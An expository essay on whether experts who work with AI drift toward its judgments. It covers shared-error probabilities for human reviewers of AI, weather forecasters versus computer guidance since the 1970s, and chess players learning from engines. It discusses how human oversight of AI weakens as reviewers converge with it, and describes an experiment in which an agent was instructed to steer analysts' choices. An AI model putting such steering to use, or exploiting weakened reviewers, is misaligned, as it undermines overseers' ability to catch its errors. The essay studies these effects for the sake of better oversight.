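# Do Experts Who Work with AI Come to Judge as It Does?

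## What convergence is, and why a reviewer's independence matters

Many professionals now work beside an AI system that gives its own answer on each case. A radiologist reads a mammogram while a program marks suspicious spots on it. A programmer reads code that a language model has just written. Organisations also ask these professionals to check the AI. Suppose a radiologist has read mammograms with the same program for eight years, and her hospital asks her to review a sample of its results and report the mistakes. She knows the work, has no money in the company that sells the program, and will look at every film herself. But eight years of seeing the program's marks may have changed what she takes for a harmless shadow, and if so, she will miss some of the same cancers it does.

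The question matters more as jobs shift from doing the work to checking it. In October 2026, the business news site Inc. Russia reported on a study by Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, of its own staff. In March, the company's AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) began working more hours in total than its employees, and by August they were working six times as many. The study estimated that even a non-technical employee would need half the working day to read everything their agents produce. In the article, a professor at Drexel University warns that an AI system may run reliably for months, so the employee gets used to checks that seldom change anything and then has to step in when the system fails.

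### Five effects that are easy to confuse

*Convergence* means a lasting movement of experts' judgments toward those an AI system gives. Suppose the radiologist now reads films without AI at another hospital. She shows convergence if she dismisses a kind of faint shadow that she used to follow up and that her old program leaves unmarked. The absence of AI matters because the test is of her *unaided judgment*, the one she reaches without seeing the AI's output on that case.

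*Deference* means accepting the AI's answer on a case while that answer is visible, whether or not one's own opinion changes. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes a radar operator who misses a target because the computer has not highlighted it, though he would have seen it unaided.

*Carryover* is any effect of earlier AI use that remains in unaided judgment. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports an example from randomized experiments with 1,222 participants. After people had used an AI for only 10 to 15 minutes, their performance on mathematics and reading tasks dropped once the experimenters took the AI away.

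*Homogenization* means that people's outputs become more like one another, whether or not they become more like the AI's. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which people with access to a language model produced ideas that varied less from person to person. *Deskilling* means that people become less able to do the work unaided. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, reported that "my coding skills are getting rusty".

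All five can occur in one person, but each can also occur without the others. A radiologist may defer to the program's marks all day and still read exactly as she did eight years ago when they are switched off. Her colleague may distrust the marks and often overrule them, yet still have adopted the program's standard for what is harmless. Radiologists' judgments can even converge on a program's without their using it, for example if they follow a new clinical guideline that its developers had trained it on. This is not carryover, because using the program did not cause the change. The mathematics experiments show carryover without convergence, since a person who gives up sooner on a problem gets no nearer to the AI's answer. They probably don't show deskilling either, because ten minutes is hardly long enough to unlearn arithmetic.

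Homogenization and convergence can each occur without the other. If ten writers ask a model for an outline and then all write against it, they may end up resembling each other but not the model. If each writer instead came to resemble a different model, all ten would have converged, but the group would be as varied as before. Deskilling is also distinct from convergence. A programmer promoted into management can lose skill without using any AI, and his mistakes need not be the ones a language model makes, while an expert who moves toward an AI that is better than she is becomes more accurate. A deskilled reviewer is worse at checking the AI's work in general, but a converged one may do well on most cases and be weak specifically on those the AI gets wrong.

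### What a second reader catches

Consider a check with two layers: the AI gives an answer and a person reviews it. An error gets through both layers only if both are wrong on the same case, and the probability of that is

P(both wrong) = P(AI wrong) × P(human wrong | AI wrong)

where the bar means "given that". The identity follows from the definition of conditional probability and assumes nothing about either party. The first factor belongs to the AI, and the reviewer can do nothing about it. The second is the share of the AI's mistakes on which the reviewer is wrong as well, so it alone decides what the check catches. *Independence* means that the reviewer is no more likely to be wrong on a case because the AI is wrong on it. A case on which the AI is wrong and the reviewer fails to notice is a *shared error*. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers are always the same answer, and nothing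 looks amiss. Where many answers are possible, the two may be wrong in different ways, and the disagreement itself can raise the alarm.

Hospitals and companies seldom know that second factor. What they may have on file is the reviewer's overall accuracy, which measures something else. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, worked with the breakdown for mammograms of women who do have cancer:

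P(human wrong) = P(human wrong | AI right) × P(AI right) + P(human wrong | AI wrong) × P(AI wrong)

If the AI is right on 95 films in 100, then 95% of the films counted in the reader's overall error rate have no AI mistake to catch. The reader's ability to catch mistakes by the AI can be measured only on the other 5%, so the overall error rate can fall even while the reader catches fewer of the AI's mistakes.

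Two readers who never influence each other can still fail together, because some cases are hard for everyone. Give each film two numbers, the chance that the program misses the cancer on it and the chance that the radiologist does, and let her look before she sees any marks. Strigini and colleagues show that the chance of both missing it is then

P(AI misses) × P(human misses) + covariance

The covariance is positive when the films that are hard for the program tend to be hard for her too. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses the same formula for software, where the idea has a long history. Knight and Leveson compared 27 programs written independently to one specification and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance.

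Berger and colleagues' data indicate how large this effect can be with AI. They pooled ten datasets, with over 41,000 human judgments on matters from skin cancer to fake videos, and simulated a procedure in which one person and an AI judge a case separately and a second person breaks any tie. When the AI was right and the first person wrong, the tiebreaker picked the right answer 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong and the first person right, the figure fell to 47%, slightly worse than a coin toss. The tiebreakers had not seen the AI's answer on the case, so people and AI share some errors from the start, and convergence would have to appear as an increase above that level.

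The covariance can also be negative. Strigini and colleagues point out that a program that is especially good at detecting the cancers radiologists find hardest could be very useful, even if it did much worse on most others. Likewise, a human reviewer is valuable partly because they make different mistakes from the AI, and that benefit shrinks as their judgment converges with the AI's.

The usual tests of independence do not detect any of this. Under IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for verifying software, the checking organisation should be technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer, and the radiologist would meet the spirit of this requirement. Ghanem argues that such separation is only a proxy for a statistical property of a reviewer and a system taken together, so the same reviewer may be independent of one system and correlated with another. The radiologist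 might audit a rival company's program very well but do a poor job on the one she uses herself.

Ghanem goes further and writes that a person's independence from a machine "erodes with exposure", but the studies he relies on are narrower. In one, programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code. In the other, people monitoring automation became less vigilant while it was reliable and recovered their vigilance when its reliability varied. Neither tested how years of exposure affect people's judgment when they work without the automation, so his claim is plausible but still needs evidence. Shared errors can also increase without people believing the AI. In a study of breast screening, Alberdi and colleagues found that the computer's output made some readers' decisions worse even when those readers said they mistrusted it. The researchers suggest several mechanisms, including the time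 spent dealing with false marks.

### Four routes toward the AI's judgment

The most straightforward route to convergence is copying the AI's answers. In an experiment by Anthropic researchers, which Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* summarises in Romanian, 50 data analysts worked with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. For each of four choices in the analysis, the researchers randomly picked one of two reasonable options and instructed the agent to favour it. The analysts chose the favoured option in 86% of decisions, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the agent had no influence. This is deference, and it becomes convergence only if copying becomes a habit, so that the analysts later give the same answers in similar cases without the agent.

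People do not always follow an AI's advice. In Berger and colleagues' datasets, those who disagreed with an AI that was right took its advice only 34% of the time. When the agent favoured the option an analyst had not chosen, the analysts dropped their stated preference in 60% of cases. The tasks differ too much for a clean comparison, but one likely reason for the gap is that the agent argued for its choice, while many of the older systems gave only a label or a probability.

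This suggests that experts can also converge with an AI by learning its reasons, which can affect more of their judgments because a reason applies to cases the AI has never handled. Mediafax reports that after the task, 77% of the analysts used at least one argument the agent had given them, sometimes in nearly the same words, and 15% said explicitly that the arguments came from the AI. A reviewer who has learned a good reason may be better able to notice when the AI departs from it, but if the reason is merely persuasive, she will find it persuasive again when she reviews the AI's work and may think it is her own.

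A person can also adopt the AI's framing of a problem, including which question to ask, which features matter, and what a finished job looks like. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reports that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its unit tests (small automatic checks of single parts). A developer who reviews from the plan can dispute every line of it and never ask what it leaves out. This shift is hard to detect from answers alone, because the reviewer may well have reached them independently within the AI's framing.

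The last way experts can come to judge as an AI does is by being scored on their agreement with it. Suppose a hospital grades trainees on how often they match a program's reading, or a firm pays people to label data and rewards labels that agree with a model's. These people can come to judge as the AI does without trusting it or seeing its answers beforehand. Scoring can also have this effect through selection. If the trainees who agree with the program pass and the others leave, the profession's judgments move toward the program's even though no one in it has changed their mind, and a study that followed individuals would find no change in their judgments.

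A common safeguard is to have reviewers commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. Strigini and colleagues thought this order protected mammogram readers better from bias, though they doubted that readers would keep to it. It stops reviewers from copying the AI's answer on the current case, but it doesn't undo the influence of reasons, framings or reward schemes that shaped their judgment earlier. Carryover matters so much for oversight because the safeguard relies on the reviewer's unaided judgment, which may already have shifted.

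### What would count as evidence

Agreement between experts and an AI is weak evidence of convergence. Both may be following the same guideline, or the expert may have chosen an AI that already agreed with her. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 31 of 95 participants said they chose their favourite AI adviser because it matched their own thinking, values or choices. Good evidence of long-run convergence would show that experts' unaided judgments had moved toward a particular AI's answers, compared with their own earlier judgments or those of similar experts who did not use it, and that the shift lasted for months or years. The most informative cases are those where the AI is wrong or its choice is arbitrary, because in other cases an expert who simply gets better at the job will also move closer to an accurate AI's answers.

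Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define three effects that a trial would need to tell apart. The "immediate effect" compares a person's first use of the AI with no use. The "habituation effect" compares using it for, say, the hundredth time with using it for the first time on the same case. The "skilling effect" compares someone who has had the AI on every earlier case and now loses it with someone who never had it, so it measures carryover from earlier use. But it covers outcomes such as patients' health, so it does not show whether the person's judgments moved toward the AI's. To find that out, researchers can record the AI's answer without showing it to the person, then compare it with what the person decided alone.

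Few studies are designed to detect any of this. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance, and only 51 dealt with how behaviour changes over repeated use. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) coded 370 effect sizes (measured differences between conditions) from research on people working with AI. Of these, 332 came from single-session studies, and none came from field studies. *SPHERE* (2025), a guide to evaluating such systems, warns that results from minutes or hours of use may partly reflect the novelty of the tool. Longer studies lose participants and can still last only weeks. An example in *Long-term Measurements* (2026) followed people's interactions with a flattering AI for three weeks.

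Usage records cover more ground but don't directly measure convergence. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code let it work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users, so they had not simply stopped watching. Some of the difference may arise because people who never trusted the agent are unlikely to reach 750 sessions. The records also include only sessions with the agent, so they don't show how these programmers would judge the same code alone.

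## Weather forecasters and computer guidance since the 1970s

Weather forecasting has a much longer record than these studies. Since the early 1970s, American forecasters have worked with a computer system that gives its own forecast, called *guidance*, for each place and day. The US National Weather Service has archived the guidance, the forecasts its staff then issued, and the weather that followed.

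Guidance starts with a physical model, a program that uses the laws of motion and heat to calculate how the atmosphere will change. The models of the 1970s worked on a coarse grid, which left out much of what makes one town colder than the next. Model output statistics (MOS) correct for this. For each weather station, statisticians take the model's past output and the weather the station then recorded, and fit a regression equation, which is the weighted sum of the model's numbers that comes closest to the recorded weather. A made-up equation for the high temperature on a winter day, in degrees Fahrenheit, might be

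high = 10 + 0.9 × (model's afternoon temperature) − 0.1 × (model's relative humidity in percent)

If the model gives 40°F and 80%, the MOS forecast is 10 + 36 − 8 = 38°F. The forecaster sees this number before she issues her own. She knows that fresh snow covers the ground and will reflect sunlight, which the equation leaves out, so she forecasts 33°F. If the thermometer reaches 34°F, the guidance was 4 degrees too warm and her forecast was 1 degree too cold. If she had issued the MOS forecast unchanged, her error would also have been 4 degrees.

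The National Weather Service (1986), in *A 20-Year Summary of National Weather Service Verification Results for Temperature and Precipitation*, dates the first MOS forecasts of rain to January 1972 and of temperature to August 1973. MOS is far simpler than a language model, but it too shows the expert a machine's answer before she gives her own.

### Snellman's warning

In January 1977, Leonard Snellman, head of scientific services in the National Weather Service's western region, told the American Meteorological Society that forecasters were handing their judgment over to computer guidance. Snellman (1977), in *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance*, wrote that a forecaster could now come to work, accept the computer's output, put it into words and leave without using any knowledge of meteorology, and that many did. He called this "meteorological cancer" because it was growing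 slowly. He thought the incentives encouraged it, since forecasters who departed from the guidance were usually criticised when they were wrong but seldom praised when they were right.

Snellman credited automation with most of the improvement in forecasts since the late 1950s. He opposed a plan, popular with some managers, to confine forecasters to the first few hours of each forecast and use the guidance unchanged for the rest. He was therefore an advocate, and his evidence of decline was weak, as he partly admitted. The national centre's 30-hour pressure charts, which forecasters drew with the help of the models, had stopped improving after 1969. Forecasters might have been contributing less, or the models might have stopped improving and left people little more to add. Snellman guessed that both were true. In Chicago, accuracy fell for six years and then rose for two. He suspected that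 forecasters there had become reluctant to depart from the guidance and that better MOS had then raised their scores, but he wanted more data.

A programme in his own region provides better evidence. From December 1975, regional headquarters sent each forecast office a weekly table showing how much its rain forecasts had improved on MOS and how it ranked against the other offices. The measure was the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened (1 for rain, 0 for none), so lower is better. Over the first winter the forecasters scored 0.098 and MOS 0.111, a difference of about 12%. Their lead over the guidance had been shrinking since MOS arrived, but that winter it widened, and for forecasts more than 12 hours ahead it was larger than ever.

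If forecasters could extend their lead within months of the first ranking, they can't have lost much skill. It seems more likely that their lead had shrunk because they were deferring to the computer guidance, and that they deferred less once managers rewarded them for improving on it. But the evidence comes from a single winter, with no comparison region and a different set of stations from earlier years.

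Snellman also reported on forecasts for airports, where low cloud and poor visibility matter most. When cloud was lower than 1,000 feet, forecasters predicted it correctly 28% of the time and MOS only 11%. MOS predicted such low cloud less than half as often as it occurred, so forecasters improved on MOS most where it tended to fail. Yet the two scored about equally under the official system, because low cloud was rare and both did well on the many clear days. *Verification of Public Weather Forecasts Available Via the Media* cites Roebber and Bosart (1996) for the general point that the relationship between a forecast's quality and its value to its users is complex.

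Snellman also had a worry closer to deskilling. Managers expected forecasters to accept the guidance on ordinary days and step in when the situation became critical. He compared this to sending an athlete into the decisive games without any practice. He also quoted a letter from J. S. Sawyer, a retired British meteorologist, who regretted that forecasters no longer met each day to discuss the weather map and wondered whether the younger ones understood the atmosphere as well as his generation had. Neither man had measurements showing whether forecasters' skill or understanding had declined.

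### Forecasters' shrinking lead

Snellman predicted that forecasts would get much worse if organisations stopped motivating forecasters to contribute. On average, forecasts improved over the following decade. The National Weather Service compared local forecasts with computer guidance at about 80 stations from 1966 to 1986. It measured skill in forecasting rain as the percentage improvement in Brier score over quoting how often it rains at that station in that month. For warm-season forecasts 12 to 24 hours ahead, based on the model run at midnight Greenwich time, local forecasters' skill rose from 27% in 1972 to 32% in 1985. The guidance's skill rose from 20% to 29%, narrowing the forecasters' lead.

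These figures are consistent with two explanations. Forecasters may have worked exactly as before while MOS caught up with them, or they may have copied MOS more and more, in which case their scores would have risen along with the guidance. Similar accuracy doesn't show that they copied it, because two sets of forecasts can become equally accurate while making errors on different days.

Later studies compared forecasters with the average of several MOS forecasts, which is harder to beat than a single one. Brooks and Doswell (1996), in *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification*, examined 590 forecasts of the day's high temperature in Oklahoma City from 1993 and 1994. The local office's forecasts were off by 2.80°F on average, the two MOS forecasts by about 3.4°F each, and the average of the two by 3.04°F. The human forecasters improved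 on the MOS average by less than that average improved on either MOS forecast.

Ten years later, human forecasters had lost their lead. Baars, Mass and Albright, in *Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts Versus Model Output Statistics*, compared forecasts at 30 stations between July and early November 2003. Human forecasters had an average temperature error of 2.35°F, against 2.29°F for a consensus of four MOS forecasts, and the consensus was also slightly better on rain. A single mild season could have favoured the consensus, but Mass and Baars (2005), in *The Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts*, found it as good as or better than human forecasts over a full year at nearly all of 29 stations. Weighting each MOS forecast by its past performance improved the consensus further.

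Forecasters at the Weather Prediction Center, which issues national forecasts, can consult models from several countries. In *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, Novak, Bailey and colleagues (2014) scored the centre's forecasts of an inch or more of rain in a day. They used the threat score, which divides the area where heavy rain was correctly forecast by the total area where it was forecast or fell. Over two decades the centre's next-day forecasts beat the two main American models by 20–40%, and from 2008 to 2012 they beat the leading European model by 5–15%. But in 2012 they were statistically no better than an automated product that combined many models and corrected their biases. For daily high temperatures five to seven days ahead, a bias-corrected average of European model runs was significantly more accurate than the forecasters. Novak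 and colleagues wrote that it was premature to claim that humans were still better, though they had tested only rain and high temperature, and had compared only two years of forecasts with the strongest guidance.

### How often forecasters depart, and whether it helps

A forecaster who has kept her own judgment should sometimes disagree with the guidance, and those disagreements should make her forecasts more accurate on average. In Oklahoma City the office departed from the MOS average by more than 5°F on only 26 of the 590 days. On seven of those days, one forecast was too warm and the other too cold, and the average of the two would have been more accurate than either. The office was closer on 11 of the other 19 days and the guidance on eight, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few cases.

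The office did better when the weather changed sharply. On the 30 days when the temperature fell by 18°F or more from the day before, its average error was 5.13°F, against 6.80°F for the MOS average. But on days of moderate cooling, it did slightly worse than the MOS average. Brooks and Doswell attribute much of that shortfall to the office's tendency to forecast about half a degree too warm.

Novak and colleagues found that in 2012 the national centre's forecasters often made small changes to MOS temperatures, which reduced the error by around 5%. They rarely made changes of 8°F or more, but these were usually in the right direction and reduced the error by nearly 15%. The forecasters also seemed to be learning, since their lead over the European model in forecasting heavy rain nearly doubled in five years. The researchers credit the improvement partly to a policy of starting from the best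 available guidance and changing it only when highly confident.

Both studies count the departures forecasters made and leave out those they should have made but didn't, which are the shared errors that matter for oversight. Brooks and Doswell's figures put a lower limit on these errors. The MOS average was wrong by more than 5°F on 82 days, and the office departed from it by that much on only 26, so the forecaster stayed within 5°F of it on at least 56 of those 82 days. We don't know how many of those 56 days a forecaster working alone would have got right, since some weather surprises everyone.

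It is also uncertain where forecasters improve most on computer guidance. Mass and Baars found that forecasters did best relative to MOS on the first day of the forecast and when temperatures were far from normal for the season. But on days when the temperature changed by at least 10°F from the day before, Baars and colleagues found that the MOS consensus had a lower error than the forecasters, 3.48°F against 3.64°F. Both results can be true, because a very cold day in the middle of a cold spell is far from normal but is not a sudden change.

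### What the archives contain

Few other professions have records like those of weather forecasting. For a given station and day, the National Weather Service archive holds the machine's forecast, the human's, and a thermometer reading that depends on neither. It covers about 100 stations and begins in April 1966, several years before MOS, so it includes forecasts from people who had never seen MOS. The Hydrometeorological Prediction Center's *Annual Mean Absolute Error Charts* go back to 1972 for temperatures three to five days ahead. A computer change in 1982 lost many local forecasts, and in the early years forecasters had some choice about which number to enter for each station, but a researcher could still use the records to track human and machine errors together over decades.

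None of the studies above did this. The closest is a chart by Baars and colleagues that follows average temperature errors through the summer and autumn of 2003. In summer the MOS consensus was slightly too cool, and so were the forecasters, by a little less. In mid-September both became too warm, and the forecasters were again slightly more accurate. The researchers take this as a sign that forecasters used MOS heavily and knew its biases, which is plausible. But the chart averages 30 stations over one season, so it can't show whether the two sets of errors were becoming more alike. Novak and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between the yearly rain scores of the national centre and one American model, but this can't show it either, because both improved over the period and some years are harder to forecast than others.

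A more serious limitation of the archive is that it contains almost no unaided judgments, because once guidance became routine, forecasters saw it before they issued anything. If a forecaster in 1985 made the same errors as MOS, her own judgment may have come to match its output, or she may have passed on its number while privately doubting it. Snellman's ranking programme is useful because it changed the incentives but not the guidance, and forecasters responded as people who still had their own views would.

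Since then, computers have supplied more of the forecaster's starting point. From 2004, specialists at the national centre built their temperature forecasts by choosing how much weight to give each model, then edited the result by hand. Local offices also share a starting point, the National Blend of Models, which combines many models into one forecast for the whole country. According to MetEd, a training site for forecasters, the project followed a 2013 review that criticised the weather service because forecasts from different offices didn't match where their areas met. The Blend deliberately makes local forecasts more alike. This makes the national map consistent, but if the Blend is wrong, neighbouring offices are now more likely to be wrong at the same time.

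AI weather models learn from decades of past weather how the atmosphere tends to develop, whereas older models calculate it from physics. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running an AI model operationally in February 2025, and the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration followed with its own that December. The comparisons above end in 2012, so they can't show whether forecasters improve on AI models or how often they depart from them.

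In 2014, Novak and colleagues already found it hard to imagine that forecasters would keep adding accuracy as the guidance improved. They made an exception for unusual weather, because statistical corrections need many past examples and rare events supply few. Models that learn from past weather may have the same weakness. If so, forecasters would be most useful on days when the weather has few precedents. But Novak and colleagues cite a warning by the meteorologist Lance Bosart that automation may wear away forecasters' ability to recognise those days.

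## Chess engines and poker solvers

Unlike the weather archive, tournament chess provides a large record of decisions that experts made without seeing the machine's answer. Chess players study with *engines*, programs that evaluate positions and recommend moves, but the rules forbid consulting one during a game. Poker players study in much the same way with programs called solvers. Unless players cheat, any effect these programs have on their play at the table is therefore carryover. However, a chess player who reaches a position she analysed at home last week may remember the engine's move, in which case her move isn't an unaided judgment.

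### How an engine scores a move

A chess engine searches ahead through possible moves and replies, scores the positions it reaches, and works back to the move that leads to the best score if the opponent also plays well. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) describes the traditional version of Stockfish, a free engine, in which human experts wrote the rules for valuing the pieces and their placement. The score is in *centipawns*, or hundredths of a pawn, so +100 means White's advantage is worth roughly one extra pawn.

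*Centipawn loss* is how much worse off a move leaves a player than the engine's best move would. In an example from *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020), Black's queen captures on the square b2, after which the engine scores White as ahead by 1.14 pawns. The engine's best move would have left White ahead by 0.95, so the capture lost 0.19 pawns, or 19 centipawns. A player's average loss per move measures how accurately she plays, provided the engine's scores are right.

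The *engine match rate* is the share of a player's moves that are the engine's first choice. Black's capture counts as a miss, just as a move that gave the queen away for nothing would. A player who often picks the engine's second choice can therefore have a low match rate and still lose hardly any centipawns. The match rate is better suited than centipawn loss to studying convergence, because it records whether players choose as the engine does even where the choice barely matters. But like any measure of agreement with an accurate AI, it also rises when players simply get better.

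Centipawn loss has a well-known flaw, which is that a pawn matters more in a close game. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026), a study of chess commentary written by language models, deals with this by turning the score *c* into a winning percentage. Its formula simplifies to

Win% = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × c))

Losing 100 centipawns in a level position lowers a player's winning chances from 50% to 41%, but the same loss lowers them only from 96.5% to 95% when the player is 900 centipawns ahead. *Game Intelligence* (2023) raises another objection, that an engine scores a position as if both sides will go on playing like the engine. A move that sets a human opponent a very hard problem may therefore count as a mistake even when it is the player's best practical chance.

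### From chess computers to AlphaZero

The first commercial chess computer, the Chess Challenger, went on sale in 1977, and the early machines played like amateurs at best. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a rematch. Kasparov (2018), in *Chess, a Drosophila of reasoning*, wrote that a chess app on a smartphone can now be stronger than Deep Blue. In 2017 Google DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which learned chess only by playing against itself. Google Arts & Culture's *How AI is Shaping the Chess World* recounts that AlphaZero then beat the chess engine Stockfish without losing a game. In September 2020 Stockfish's developers released version 12, a free download that added a neural network to the engine's evaluation.

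The direction of influence is easier to judge with AlphaZero than with traditional engines. People wrote a traditional engine's rules and often supplied its openings, so when players agreed with it, the engine might have reflected human play rather than influenced it. Levene and Bar-Ilan, in *Comparing Typical Opening Move Choices Made by Humans and Chess Engines*, looked at 26 positions and found a strong association between the opening moves in human games and those in games between machines. But programmers can build an engine's opening book, its stored list of first moves, from databases of human games, so the association can't show whether players influenced engines or engines influenced players.

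Even with AlphaZero, agreement between experts and the machine does not always show that one influenced the other. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) reports that AlphaZero strongly favours the Berlin Defence, a solid opening for Black that human experts also rate highly. Vladimir Kramnik had made the Berlin famous in 2000, when he used it to take the world title from Kasparov. That was 17 years before AlphaZero existed, so the experts and AlphaZero came to favour the opening separately.

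The better evidence of influence comes from openings that changed when the engines did. To prepare for a game, a player sets up the opening her opponent usually plays, lets the engine search it for a long time, and looks for a strong move that the opponent may not have studied. She then memorises the replies. TechSpot, a technology news site, reports that masters often play the first 10 to 20 moves from memory. In *How the AI Revolution Impacted Chess (1/2)*, Doknjas describes one approach against the Grünfeld Defence that spread quickly from 2019, as leading players were adopting neural-network engines. He adds that players revised old lines in every popular opening where the newer and traditional engines disagreed.

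This looks like convergence in the choice of openings, although Doknjas argues from selected games and does not count how often players switched. Much of it also comes from memorizing moves, which is why a study of players' accuracy mentioned in *Game Intelligence* left out the first 15 moves of every game. To learn whether engines have changed how players think, researchers need to look at positions beyond the moves players have prepared.

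In centaur chess, players may consult an engine throughout the game. *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compared the same players in conventional, centaur and engine tournaments and concluded that adopting AI made people's traditional competitive skills obsolete. This result concerns play with an engine's help, so it doesn't show what happens to the players' judgment when they return to playing without one.

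### What players learned from chess computers

Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), in *Training with AI*, used unequal access to early chess computers to estimate what people learned from them. Western Europeans could buy the machines from 1977. In practice, Soviet players could not until about 1989, because the Soviet Union made no competitive product and a Western embargo blocked imports. The researchers compared how the two groups' results changed over time, which removed the effects of anything that influenced both equally, such as advances in chess theory. If the computers mattered, a gap between the groups should have opened after 1977 and closed after 1989.

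That is what happened among the roughly 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games they studied. The two groups followed the same trend before 1977, the Western players pulled ahead, and after 1989 the trends came back together. The average gain was about 11 points of Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. Under the Elo system, a player's expected score (counting a draw as half a win) is

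expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where *d* is her rating minus her opponent's. An 11-point lead raises it from 50% to 51.6%. That is a small gain, but it is an average over everyone who lived where the computers were on sale, including people who never owned one. Players weaker than the best machine available gained more, which makes sense if they were learning from it.

Much else changed in the Soviet Union around 1989, so the researchers looked for an effect more specific to computers. Early chess computers always opened the same way with White, so people who practised against them usually took White. Access to computers lowered players' average centipawn loss by 0.71 in games with White and by 0.38 in games with Black. Only the improvement with White was statistically significant, and the difference between the two colours was not significant. Across all games, the effect on accuracy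 was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The evidence that computers made people stronger therefore comes mostly from ratings and results, with weak support from the moves.

Gaessler and Piezunka examined 93,306 games between Western and Soviet players and counted the worst tenth of moves by centipawn loss as blunders. An opponent's blunder raised the chance of winning by 32 percentage points for players without access to computers and by a little under 30 points for players with access. A machine does not get tired or lose concentration, so people who practised with one had met fewer sudden lapses and were slightly worse at taking advantage of them, though they still won more games overall.

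Both effects are carryover, but neither shows convergence. The researchers scored every move with a modern version of Stockfish, which is far stronger than any machine people could buy in the 1980s, so their results can't show whether players picked up the habits of the computers they owned. The gap in handling blunders is still relevant to people who check AI, because someone who learns a job mainly from an AI's work may be poor at noticing the kinds of error that rarely appeared in it.

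It is also unclear whether chess computers made people play more alike. Between 1980 and 1988, the spread of ratings grew about half as much in Western Europe as in the Soviet Union, but this doesn't show that moves became more alike, because players of similar strength can choose very different moves. The abstract of a talk on an early version of the research, *Where AI Is A Game Changer*, reported that players with access to computers used more diverse moves. That claim deserves little weight because the published abstract doesn't repeat it.

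### More draws, and more varied first moves

Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026), in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, studied how chess results changed when much stronger engines arrived. Their data cover 3.9 million games at slow time limits from 2015 to 2023. About 24% of games ended in a draw until early 2020, and about 28% from late 2021 on. The share of draws also rose, from 30% to 34%, when the same two players met in both periods with the same colours, so the increase was not due to different people entering tournaments.

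Ratings barely changed over the same years, but a rating depends only on results against other rated players, so an improvement shared by everyone wouldn't raise it. Draw rates are more informative because stronger players draw more often. After the change, players rated 2000 drew about as often as players rated 2144 had before it, and players rated 1700 drew about as often as players rated 1906 had. Ben-Moshe and Genesove interpret this as a general rise in playing strength, larger among weaker players, and suggest that the release of Stockfish 12 probably caused it.

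The timing is consistent with engines having caused the increase, but the pandemic fell between the two periods and changed much about how people played and studied. Ben-Moshe and Genesove did not observe the moves, or who used an engine. Even if engines did cause the increase, players may have come to understand the game better, or they may have memorised more lines that lead to safe, level positions. TechSpot describes such memorisation among top players, who follow engine-checked sequences that both know to be equal. A draw reached this way is mostly evidence of good memory. In the 2018 world championship match, Magnus Carlsen and Fabiano Caruana drew all 12 classical games.

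If players were copying the same engines, their openings might also become less varied. A common measure of variety is *entropy*, which is highest when all options are equally likely and zero when everyone picks the same one. White has 20 possible first moves, so an even choice among them has an entropy of log₂(20), or 4.32 bits. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) reports that the entropy of AlphaZero's first-move preferences started at this maximum and fell during training to between 2.76 and 3.02 bits in three runs. That is about as varied as an even choice among seven or eight moves.

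Human players, by contrast, took up a wider range of first moves over five centuries. In most of the earliest recorded games, White begins by moving the king's pawn two squares. First moves therefore show no sign that engines have narrowed human play, though a trend over five centuries reveals little about the last few decades. Players who start differently may also be following the same engine's advice by the tenth move, so a measure of homogenization would have to count their choices there. In Go, where draws are very rare, researchers have examined the moves themselves.

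### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

A player can memorise an engine's move without knowing why it is good, and the engine's output does little to explain it. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) concludes that the sequences engines recommend are often too long and complex for most players to follow. Top players nevertheless seem to have picked up some general ideas from AlphaZero. In *AlphaZero Ideas* (Marginal Revolution, 2022), the economist Tyler Cowen discusses a paper in which Julio González-Díaz and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta argue that Carlsen learned and adopted new ideas from it, including advancing the pawn at the edge of the board more often. Cowen agrees that this was a new idea but thinks it improved play very little. He credits the internet with far more of the overall improvement, because it helped to find good players.

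*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tested directly whether experts could learn such ideas. AlphaZero's neural network turns each position into a long list of numbers. The researchers searched these lists for patterns that distinguished the plans AlphaZero chose from the worse ones it had explored, and called each pattern a concept. They kept a concept only if examples of it could teach an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero to choose the same moves, and only if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games. The teaching test alone eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

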